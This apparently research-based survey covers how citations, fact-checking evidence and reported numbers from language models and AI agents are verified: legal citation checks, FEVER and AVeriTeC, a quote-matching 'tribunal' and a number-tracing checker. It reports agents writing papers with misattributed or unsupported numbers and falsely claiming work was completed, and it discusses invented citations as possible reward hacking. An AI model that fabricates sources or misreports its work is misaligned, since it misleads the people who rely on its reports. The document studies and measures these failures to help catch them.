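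Verma tried asking the models to do the checking themselves. A stricter prompt told them to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, and not to write "expressly states" unless they do. On court opinions every model caught more swapped pages, but every model also flagged more valid citations. A model could get both results just by becoming more suspicious. The last column below estimates how many swapped pages each model would have caught if its discrimination had stayed the same and only its strictness had changed. (The estimate uses the standard equal-variance model from signal detection theory.)

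| Model | Swapped pages caught, before and after | Valid citations flagged, before and after | Catch rate expected from strictness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5%, 51.5% | 4.1%, 5.1% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5%, 68.8% | 11.6%, 16.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2%, 77.9% | 11.9%, 36.4% | 86% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall but not more selective. This conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse than extra strictness alone would predict, and roughly fits GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, however, seems to have become better at telling good citations from bad ones.

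Some of the apparent misses may have been correct, because a swapped page may sometimes support the passage by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

### Misquotes that keep the meaning

*Who Checks the Citations?* introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts containing several types of planted citation error. One type is a harder kind of misquote, in which the researchers replaced one or two words of a real quotation with synonyms. In one example, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions".

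The altered sentence still means the same thing, so a verifier that judges only support should accept it, even though the court never wrote that sentence. A strict text search rejects it, but a fuzzy search may accept it because eight of the ten words still match.

GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and read the opinions, caught 95.2% of the misquotes. It caught 83.2% of the cases where the text misrepresented a decision, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Free copies of court opinions often lack page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

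GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one.

### Real sources that the checker could not find

Some of these false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions that the agents searched. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 others through wider searches.

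Whether a failed lookup is good evidence of invention depends on how complete the database is. Let g be the share of citations that are real and c the share of real ones that the database contains, and suppose that no invented citation ever matches. Then the probability that a missing citation is invented is

(1 − g) / ((1 − g) + g(1 − c))

In a separate experiment, *Who Checks the Citations?* found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of the citations in the legal documents it drafted. At that rate, if a database held 99% of real cases, 88% of the citations missing from it would be invented. The figure falls to 58% with 95% coverage and to 26% with 80% coverage, where rejecting missing citations by default would mostly remove real cases. Canada has a free public database with nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, and a Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect people to check a case with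 a simple search.

The problem is larger when citations come from many fields. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied whether the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it invent more sources. Naboulsi preregistered the hypotheses and methods, then collected 40,840 citations from twelve open-weight models answering legal, scientific and medical questions. A program looked up each citation in databases such as Crossref, PubMed and CourtListener and labelled it real, fabricated or unverifiable.

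In a pilot, this program agreed with human labels on only 46% of 50 citations, partly because it couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one its databases don't cover. It also couldn't judge whether a real work supported the claim. Since 44 of the citations were real, the program must have mislabelled at least 21 real ones.

Naboulsi therefore added a second stage, in which a language model with web search examined the 31,980 citations in the main study that the program had not confirmed. If the model judged a citation real or fabricated, that judgment replaced the program's label. A wrong year or journal counted as a minor error, but a real title attached to another work's authors counted as a fabrication.

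The second stage classified about 13,900 of these citations as real, and a later hand-check found 43 of 45 such classifications correct. The databases alone had confirmed only 8,860, so rejecting every citation they failed to confirm would have discarded more real citations than it kept.

Naboulsi validated the second stage twice, and was the only person to label the citations in both checks. On the 50 pilot citations, the two stages together agreed with the human labels 96% of the time. Calling every citation real would have scored 88%, and the difference could easily be chance. The second check used 150 citations from the main study, chosen to include more fabrications. After weighting to match the full set, accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. When the model called a citation fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60 cases, so its usual mistake was to reject a real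 source.

The second check also found that 8 of the 20 sampled citations that the program had accepted were fabricated. The language model had never examined these citations. A lookup can wrongly succeed, for example, when an invented reference carries the identifier of a different, real article. Naboulsi had the model re-examine 6,852 accepted citations whose errors could affect the results, and it judged 27% of them fabricated.

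The model's verdicts also drifted during the study. Early in the run it called 37% of the citations fabricated, and later 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. When Naboulsi had it judge 500 citations a second time, roughly one verdict in six changed. The model had web search but no direct access to CourtListener, and it reached a verdict on nearly half of the legal citations after a single lookup. Naboulsi suspects that some of those lookups confirmed only that a case of that name exists.

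For about 4,400 citations, the model couldn't reach a verdict, sometimes because a publisher's site blocked it. Those citations kept the program's original label, so a real article that was missing from the databases and behind a paywall could still count as fabricated.

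## Fact-checking: the FEVER scoring rule and a tribunal that must quote

Fact-checking research has tied credit to evidence since at least 2018. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) released 185,445 short claims that annotators had written by altering facts from Wikipedia. A system had to label each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". To earn credit for "supported" or "refuted", it also had to return a complete set of Wikipedia sentences that justified the verdict. A verdict of "not enough information" required no evidence.

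One claim stated that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A system had to return one sentence that placed the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gave the county's population rank. It received no credit for returning only one. Claims that needed more than one sentence of evidence made up 16.82% of the total.

The researchers' own system chose the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to provide the right evidence. Some of that gap arose because the annotators had missed valid evidence. Ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the evidence that expert annotators found without a time limit. In 21.85% of the 961 apparent mistakes that Thorne and colleagues examined, the system had retrieved evidence that the annotators had not recorded.

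The rule also rewarded programs that declined to give a verdict. The three labels were equally common in the test set, so a program that always answered "not enough information" would have scored 33.33%, more than the researchers' own system. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the first public competition. The best of 23 teams scored 64.21% (68.21% without the evidence condition), and eight teams scored below 33.33%.

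*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) kept the evidence condition and applied it to 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions and answers with web sources. They also had a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for claims that are technically true but omit important context.

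The same fact can appear on many web pages, so the scoring program compared the wording of a system's evidence with the annotators' evidence and gave no credit below a similarity of 0.25. A competent human checker could easily have failed this test. When two sets of annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their evidence had an average similarity of only 0.22, often because they had used different sources to reach the same verdict.

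The 2025 *AVeriTeC* competition scored evidence with a language model instead of the word comparison. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the model breaks the annotators' evidence into separate facts, and that a verdict still counts only if the evidence score is above a threshold. The winning team had come third the year before and had made no major change to its system. In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the team attributes part of its rise to the new scoring method.

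### How the tribunal reaches a verdict

FEVER and *AVeriTeC* apply the evidence condition when they score a system. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* builds it into the system, in a procedure the researchers call a tribunal. They compared the tribunal with simpler methods on 300 *AVeriTeC* claims.

For each claim, every method received the same packet, usually eight passages. The packet mixed the annotators' questions and answers for that claim with similar-looking ones written for other claims. No method could search for anything else, so the results measure how well the models read and decide, not how well they find evidence. A hearing is one run of the tribunal on one claim, and it has four steps.

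1. Two proposers read the packet and submit findings. Each finding states that certain quotations support or refute the claim. One proposer looks for the strongest case and the other for counter-evidence and missing qualifications, but both may argue either way.
2. A program carries out the quote match. Each quotation must be an unbroken stretch of the passage it cites, at least two words and eight characters long. The program ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks.
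3. An auditor makes the support judgement. It sees the claim, the passages and the quotations, but not who proposed them or what they are meant to prove, because models tend to drift towards an answer they have been shown. It decides whether the quotations show that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither.
4. The program admits a finding if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's, the quotations cover the whole claim, and the inference passes several further rules. If every admitted finding supports the claim, the verdict is "supported". If every one refutes it, the verdict is "refuted". Admitted findings on both sides give "conflicting evidence", and if there are none the tribunal abstains.

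A verdict reached this way, together with its quotations, is a certificate. The tribunal never certifies "not enough information".

### What the tribunal lost by abstaining

In the main comparison, every role used the same small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (9B). The alternatives to the tribunal were a single judge, which read the packet once and gave a verdict, and a vote of five, in which the same judge read the passages in five different orders. The vote and the tribunal used about the same amount of compute.

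| | Single judge | Vote of five | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all 300 claims | 186 | 196 | 164 |
| Right, of 105 supported claims | 72 | 74 | 69 |
| Right, of 105 refuted claims | 74 | 83 | 61 |
| Right, of 45 "not enough information" claims | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Right, of 45 conflicting claims | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Decided verdicts (all except "not enough information") | 203 | 212 | 166 |
| Share of decided verdicts that were right | 75% | 77% | 78% |

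The extra checking barely improved precision. The tribunal gave 14 fewer wrong decided verdicts than the single judge (36 against 50), but also 23 fewer right ones (130 against 153). It is therefore the better choice of the two only if a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a missing right one. The vote of five gave fewer wrong verdicts than the judge and more right ones.

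The tribunal abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had answered correctly. The study scores an abstention as "not enough information", which is the correct answer for 45 of the claims. The published counts imply that the judge had given that answer on 28 of the 63, so the tribunal was also right on those and lost only the other 35 by abstaining. Without credit for abstentions, the tribunal would have been right on 130 claims instead of 164.

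The tribunal tended to abstain on harder claims. The single judge was right on 73% of the claims the tribunal certified and 48% of those where it abstained.

Most rejections came from the support judgement. The proposers submitted 388 findings with at least one genuine quotation, and the tribunal admitted 208. For 129 of the other 180, the auditor decided that the quotations showed neither that the claim was true nor that it was false. For 27, it drew the opposite conclusion from the proposer. In the remaining 24 cases, the auditor and the proposer agreed, but one of the program's rules blocked the finding. Nobody checked how many of the rejected findings were sound.

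### Why it never recognised conflicting evidence

To certify a conflict, the tribunal needs one admitted finding that the whole claim is true and another that it is false. A misleading claim often doesn't produce such a pair. If a politician quotes a true figure but leaves out the context, one passage proves the figure and others qualify the claim, but no single passage refutes it. The auditor is instructed to note passages that qualify the claim, but the program doesn't use those notes when it derives the verdict.

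An early system built by Schlichtkrull and colleagues used nearly the same rule but had the opposite problem of reporting too many conflicts. It labelled a claim as conflicting whenever it found evidence on both sides, and it often mistook added context for a refutation. Even with the annotators' own evidence, only 10% of its "conflicting" verdicts were right. This kind of rule produces far too many conflicts when support is judged loosely and almost none when it is judged strictly.

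Other systems also do badly on these claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports on a competition to check claims that combine images and text. All the systems scored close to zero both on claims with conflicting evidence and on claims with insufficient evidence.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) suggests that models often notice a conflict and choose a side anyway. Xu gave four recent models 150 conflicting *AVeriTeC* claims. The prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of it, but the models still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21% to 48% of the claims. One example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods.

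In a fresh conversation, Xu then asked the models whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side. They wrongly reported a conflict in less than 12% of the cases where choosing a side had been correct. A tribunal could ask the auditor this question about the whole packet, instead of waiting for two opposing quotations. This approach would need testing, because Xu also found that asking models to break the decision into parts made them label some one-sided evidence as conflicting.

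### Names missing from a passage, and three figures that a rule blocked

According to one claim, two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage in the packet described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the attackers. *AVeriTeC*'s annotators had marked the claim as supported, and the 9B judge gave the same verdict, calling the missing names "a minor gap". A larger Qwen judge with 27 billion parameters (27B) and Google's Gemma 4 31B both answered "not enough information".

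The tribunal's outcome depended on which model served as auditor. The researchers ran six versions with different models in the roles. The two versions with a 9B auditor certified the claim as supported, and the four with a 27B or Gemma auditor abstained.

The abstaining auditors were following their instructions, which required evidence for the whole claim. Their reading would be right for a newspaper about to print the names. The annotators seem to have reasoned that two such attacks with identical sentences were unlikely. The tribunal could not accept an inference like this, however probable, unless its auditor was willing to overlook the gap in the evidence.

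The second example is a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The packet contained three figures, 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and the 9B, 27B and Gemma judges all answered "refuted". In the version of the tribunal with 27B models in every role, both proposers quoted the three figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. The program then blocked the finding because it accepts a numerical comparison only if the period being compared appears in the claim. The auditor had given the period as 2017–2020, and the claim had no date. All six versions of the tribunal abstained.

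The rule exists to stop a figure for one year from refuting a claim about another. That would be a risk if the claim had said 12%, but tourism's share would have to more than double to reach 24%. A program could compare the gap with the spread of the known figures and block the finding only if ordinary variation might explain the gap. The researchers had written the rule for a version that read archived web pages, and it was the most common reason the program blocked a finding the auditor had accepted.

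### Rules that can only reject

The same research group measured the effect of such rules separately. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a single 9B judge that marked each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and then gave a verdict. A program changed the verdict to "not enough information" if the judge's reply didn't justify it. A verdict of "supported", for example, needed at least one passage marked as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more. The judge cited passages but didn't have to copy from them, so this tests default rejection without a quote match.

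The researchers ran the judge on 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and *AVeriTeC*, using small collections built from the annotators' evidence. Of the 24 verdicts that the rules changed, ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine went from one wrong verdict to another. The number of right verdicts fell from 71 to 65 on the 100 *AVeriTeC* claims and rose by one on the 193 Wikipedia claims.

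One rule caused most of the damage. It required a second check on any claim that reported what someone had said, which it identified by searching for words like "said" and "declared". It flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Seven of the ten verdicts this check blocked were correct. A better word list would fix some of these errors, so part of the six-point loss on *AVeriTeC* comes from a bug.

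Two of the other rejections happened because the program required a single decisive passage. In each case, two passages together supported the claim. The judge gave the right verdict but marked each passage as only partial support, so the program rejected the verdict. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but any verifier that checks passages one at a time can make this mistake.

Some of the rejected replies contained the right answer. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found the sentence that contradicts this, marked it as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the inconsistency and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

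Taking the verdict from the judge's own marks would have given the right answer here and in the four other cases like it. The researchers gave ten judges the same packets and found 27 such contradictions. In 19 of them, the marks pointed to the right answer. So when a check finds an inconsistency, it may be better to repair the reply or ask again than to reject it.

The rules' effect on the number of right verdicts also depends on the judge. Across the ten judges, the rules removed 57 right verdicts and produced 22. One judge gained four right verdicts overall. Another lost fifteen, mainly because it often reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim even when its verdict was right. A team that changes its model would therefore have to measure the rules' effect again.

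The 9B judge also abstained when the rules didn't require it to. Given the annotators' complete evidence, it answered "not enough information" on 15 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. In four of these cases, the evidence showed that the claim had started on a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators treated that as a refutation, but the judge's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages didn't address the event itself. As with GopherCite's Red Bull question, there may be no better evidence to quote. Four other claims required a further step, such as dividing one figure by another to check a percentage.

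Pavlíček and colleagues could distinguish these abstentions from the rejections only because they had saved each verdict before and after the rules were applied. The judge would have seemed to abstain too often if they had looked only at the final scores.

### Replacing the judge's verdict instead of rejecting it

In a second arrangement, which *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* calls replacement, an abstention by the tribunal doesn't count as a rejection. The single judge gives a verdict first. If the tribunal then issues a certificate, it replaces that verdict. If the tribunal abstains or fails to finish, the judge's verdict stands.

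With 9B models throughout, replacement was right on 195 claims, compared with 186 for the judge alone and 164 for the tribunal alone. The certificates corrected 16 of the judge's mistakes and overturned 7 (3.8%) of its right verdicts. The researchers had predicted that no version would overturn more than 2% of the right verdicts, but all six did, at rates between 3.8% and 5.1%. Every version still corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

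The gain is modest, with a 95% interval of zero to six percentage points, and the vote of five was right on 196 claims at a similar cost. Reordering the passages alone changed whether the answer was right on 8% of the claims.

The certificates also help identify which verdicts are more likely to be right. After replacement, 166 of the 300 verdicts have a certificate, and 78% of those are right. The other 134 are the judge's own, and only 49% of those are right. A fact-checking desk could use the tribunal for triage, publishing the verdicts with certificates after a quick look and sending the rest to a person. Agreement among the five votes might serve the same purpose. They were unanimous on 200 claims, but the study doesn't report how often the unanimous verdicts were right.

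A quick look may not be enough, though, because a certificate can reach the right verdict through a bad argument. In an earlier trial on 100 claims, with passages retrieved from archived web pages, replacement corrected three of the judge's verdicts. The researchers read those three certificates and found that two relied on faulty reasoning. They haven't had people assess the certificates in the larger study, so 78% is an upper limit on the share whose quotations justify the verdict.

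### A genuine quotation about something else

Replacement is riskier when the packet lacks the evidence. To test this, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Abstaining was then usually the best response, but the 9B judge still gave a decided verdict on 43 of the 300 claims. The 9B tribunal did so on 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

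One of the 38 was the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". The packet included a question and answer about an unrelated news story. The question was where "this statement" had been released, and the answer was a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted this as a refutation. The auditor agreed that the quote identified the source of the claim as a prank website, and the program certified the claim as refuted.

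Every check had worked as designed. The quotation was genuine, and the auditor and the proposers agreed about what it showed. But the passage shared only the number 365 with the claim, and it didn't identify the statement it was about. The 9B judge had abstained on the same packet, so replacing its answer would have turned a sensible abstention into an unfounded verdict. Attaching the original claim to each passage would probably have prevented the error.

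Such cases were fairly rare. The auditor admitted only 12% of the findings in this test, compared with 54% when the evidence was present. Of the 38 certificates, 28 matched the fact-checkers' verdict, either because a passage happened to be relevant to the claim or because the models could answer without the evidence. If only abstention counts as correct in this test, replacement lowered the 9B judge's score by five percentage points, more than it had raised the score when the evidence was present.

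### The auditor's caution decides the outcome

The six versions of the tribunal show that the auditor matters most. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. Agreement fell to 72% to 75% when the proposers were the same but the auditors differed in size. Using Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, by far the weakest of the four judges, as a proposer in one version did no visible harm.

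The auditor has so much influence because the proposers can only submit quotations, and the verdict follows from the auditor's reading of them. The tribunal therefore behaves much like a second judge that reads one finding at a time, and it is as cautious as its auditor. The 27B model was more cautious than the 9B model in both roles. As a single judge, it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model. As an auditor, it admitted 68 supporting findings from the same 9B proposers, compared with 106 for the 9B auditor.

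A stricter auditor might be worth having if it were better at telling good evidence from bad. The test with the evidence removed gives a rough way to check. The last column below estimates discrimination from the two counts beside it, with the same equal-variance model as in the legal citation test. It treats a decided verdict as a hit when the packet held the annotators' evidence and as a false alarm when it didn't. (This is generous, since some of the verdicts in the first column were wrong.)

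| | Decided with the evidence | Decided without it | Estimated discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 203 | 43 | 1.5 |
| 27B judge | 146 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Tribunal with 9B auditor | 166 | 38 | 1.3 |
| Tribunal with 27B auditor | 149 | 25 | 1.4 |

With 300 claims, differences this small could be due to chance. The larger model and the tribunal's extra steps mostly made the system decide less often, both when it had the evidence and when it didn't. The share of certificates that were right stayed between 77% and 81% in all six versions, which fits this reading.

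The result may not hold for stronger models. The researchers developed their prompts with the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A prompt that told the 27B model which inferences to accept might have removed much of its reluctance.

An auditor from a different developer didn't make the tribunal's errors more independent either. On claims that the 27B judge got wrong, the tribunal's certificates were also wrong in 32 of 59 cases with a Gemma auditor, compared with 24 of 52 with a 27B auditor. As single judges, Gemma and the 27B model were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

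Pairing a cautious judge with a more decisive auditor worked better. When a tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor was allowed to replace the 27B judge's verdicts, the number of correct verdicts rose from 156 to 186. The 9B judge alone had also reached 186, in about a sixth of the combined time of the two 27B-based stages.

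## Numbers in papers written by AI agents: a strict source checker

AI agents now run experiments and write up the results as papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on this work in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and every agent attempted all 15. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 resulting papers on research integrity. In 85 of them, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

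Most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed, meaning that they occurred in the agents' files only as the result of something else, such as a different experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) searched those files for the source of each number in a sample from 18 of the papers. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable (a result file gave that value for the quantity the paper described), 47 were misattributed, and 6 had no source in the files. After weighting to represent all the numbers in the sampled papers, 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

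One paper, for example, reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but in the files that figure is the baseline's. Another reported a standard deviation as an error rate.

Agents that read company filings make the same mistake. One test question in *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of one member firm. The whole group held 2,854,645. Errors of this type, which also include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, made up between 67.5% and 81.8% of failing claims, depending on the agent.

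### Why finding the number is not enough

The obvious check is to search the agent's files for the number. A misattributed number passes because it is in the files. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples, the search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, counting misattributed and missing ones together. GopherCite had a similar problem when its genuine quotations didn't support its answers, but numbers also match by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues raised each reported number by seven units in its last decimal place, 88% of the altered values still appeared in the files.

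That 88% also weakens the finding about misattribution. A number that an agent invented would probably match something by chance, and the annotators' rules would then class it as misattributed. The high share of misattributed numbers therefore can't show by itself that agents were misplacing real results. The sources of the matches are better evidence, because only a few numbers matched unrelated lines, as when a multiplier of 1.57 matched a timing of 1.57 seconds. The others matched related results, such as those from another arm of the same experiment.

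Similarly, the benchmark's own judge found hard-coded values in only 1% of the relevant checks, but a mismatch between paper and code in 52%. Still, Lee and colleagues count 68 papers that falsely describe some piece of work as completed, so misplaced numbers explain only part of the failures.

### How the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on results in the agent's files. It is an ordinary program with no language model, and it works in five steps.

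1. **Extract the claims.** The program takes every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption. It skips whole numbers and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many things.
2. **Find candidate entries.** It searches the result files for values that round to the reported number. It ignores the agent's code and prose, because repeating a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also ignores bulk data, such as long lists of raw values.
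3. **Score the context.** Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words that label a candidate, including its file name. The candidate's score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). Shared words raise the score, and extra words in the label lower it. The program keeps the best candidate's score.
4. **Try decoys.** It repeats the search and scoring for up to ten nearby values, which differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place.
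5. **Decide.** It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

The researchers fixed the threshold and the decoy rule before anyone labelled a number, so they could not tune either to the labels. They later made one correction, which stopped the program from treating copies of the paper as evidence.

In an invented example, a table gives the baseline's test error on the heat task as 0.144. The agent's file has two entries, labelled "heat, baseline, test, error" and "heat, proposed, test, error". The table's five words are baseline, test, error, heat and task. The baseline entry shares four of them and scores 4/(√5 × √5), or 0.80. The proposed method's entry shares three and scores 3/(√6 × √5), or 0.55. The outcome depends on which values the file holds.

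| Baseline's error in the file | Proposed method's error in the file | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.144 | 0.144 | Certifies the number, correctly choosing the baseline entry |
| 0.152 | 0.144 | Doesn't certify it, because the decoy 0.152 matches the baseline entry and scores 0.80 against 0.55 |
| 0.190 | 0.144 | Certifies it wrongly, because 0.55 is above the threshold and no decoy matches |

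The decoys catch the misattribution only if the right value is one of them. Otherwise the checker relies on the threshold, which can miss the error because two results can share most of their labels but differ in one crucial word.

Scores in real papers are usually lower, because a sentence contains many words that no file label would include. A correctly reported entropy of 0.8749 scored 0.38. A misattributed result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just below the threshold.

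### What the checker certified and what it missed

The researchers labelled a development sample first, then a held-out confirmation sample from eight unused papers.

| | Development sample | Confirmation sample |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers labelled | 151 | 60 |
| Certified | 56 | 29 |
| Certified and traceable | 51 (91%) | 27 (93%) |
| Not certified | 95 | 31 |
| Not certified but traceable | 61 | 19 |
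| Traceable share of uncertified numbers, after weighting | 72% | 57% |

Across both samples, 78 of 85 certified numbers were traceable, a precision of 92%. The researchers deliberately included extra certified numbers to measure precision, so the results need weighting to represent the papers as a whole. With that weighting, the checker certified only 23% of the numbers, and its recall was about a third (0.34 in the confirmation sample).

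Most of the separation between traceable and misattributed numbers comes from the context score. Without the decoy test, the checker would have certified 103 of the 211 numbers, 95 of them traceable. The decoy test therefore removed 17 traceable numbers and only one unsupported number. However, it also protects against invented numbers that happen to match a plausible label. It reduced the share of deliberately altered values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

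Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker missed. For 13, it found the right entry, but the score was just too low, typically because the sentence reported several results at once. For 18, another entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. The other 6 came from dense grids of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well. Clearer labels in the files would probably have let the checker trace many of these numbers.

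The labels have weaknesses too. Two annotators' labels for 48 numbers in the confirmation sample had a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.89 after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 numbers from the development sample, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The 72% figure may therefore be somewhat too high.

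### If "not verified" meant "false"

Out of 100 numbers from papers like those in the confirmation sample, the checker would certify about 23. Of the remaining 77, about 44 would be traceable and 33 unsupported. A reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would therefore wrongly reject about 44 numbers while catching 33 unsupported ones. At the development sample's rate, 72 of every 100 such rejections would be wrong.

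Rejecting all the uncertified numbers is better than accepting them all only if accepting a bad number does more than 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one (2.6 times at the development rate). A journal might reject them all when deciding which numbers to print, but an investigator should not do so when deciding whether to allege misconduct, because a false accusation is usually worse than a missed case.

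Reading unverified results as false can even reverse a comparison. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, used a coding agent to compare 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers with the accompanying code. It classed 50.0% as verified, 21.2% as fabricated and 28.8% as unverifiable. (*FABSCORE* counts any discrepancy with the code or logs as fabrication, so a misattributed number could fall under that heading.)

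Some of the papers came from a 2025 conference for research with an AI as the main author. *FABSCORE* classed 53.6% of the claims in the rejected papers as fabricated and 11.7% of those in the accepted papers. But the accepted papers had far more unverifiable claims (68.5% against 16.5%). If unverifiable claims counted as fabricated, the accepted papers would have the higher fabrication rate, at about 80% against 70%.

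Comparisons between agents have a similar problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled samples the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But they drew about 40% of the labelled numbers from certified ones, whichever agent wrote the paper, which makes the two rates more similar. If the checker certifies 63% of Sol's numbers and about nine in ten of those certified numbers are traceable, it must find roughly half or more of Sol's traceable numbers, well above the third it finds across all agents. Some of the gap may come from how clearly the agents label their files.

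### A language model with the same precision

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier. They gave it the annotators' written guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. The first five rows below cover the 129 labelled numbers that were not used to tune any method.

| | LLM verifier | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 102 | 57 |
| Accepted and traceable | 91 | 51 |
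| Accepted but unsupported | 11 | 6 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Recall, without weighting | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 in the full set of 211 | 19 | 7 |

The two verifiers have the same precision because the language model accepts more good numbers and more bad ones, in about the same proportion as the strict checker. The language model accepted 102 numbers, of which 11 were bad, and the strict checker accepted 57, of which six were bad. In the full set of 211, the language model accepted 19 unsupported numbers, almost three times as many as the strict checker, and all 19 were misattributed.

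On the 129 numbers, the language model accepted 40 more traceable numbers than the checker and 5 more unsupported ones. For a team that can use only one of the two, the language model is the better choice unless accepting an unsupported number does more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a traceable one. Its discrimination (d′) is also higher, at about 2.3 compared with 1.1 for the checker, when estimated with the equal-variance method used for the legal citations. The checker costs almost nothing to rerun, gives the same answer each time and shows which entry it relied on. The language model also depended on the checker to find the candidate entries.

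### Certify, or send to a person

Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose treating a certificate as strong evidence that a number comes from the result the paper describes. It does not show that the experiment was sound. A number without a certificate goes to a person to check, and the missing certificate doesn't count against it. The question stays open until that check is done, whereas in the tribunal's replacement arrangement an abstention left the judge's verdict standing.

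They suggest letting the checker certify the numbers it can and having a language model triage the rest. Their counts for the 129 numbers suggest that the language model should see the certified numbers too.

| | Numbers | Traceable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Only the language model accepts | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Only the checker accepts | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither accepts | 22 | 3 | 19 |

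The checker certified five numbers that the language model rejected, and all five were unsupported. Requiring both to agree would have removed five of the checker's six mistakes without losing any traceable numbers. A person could then start with the 27 numbers in the last two rows, which contain 24 of the 35 unsupported ones. The counts are small, but they suggest that rejecting claims by default is much safer after two different kinds of verifier have declined them than after one.

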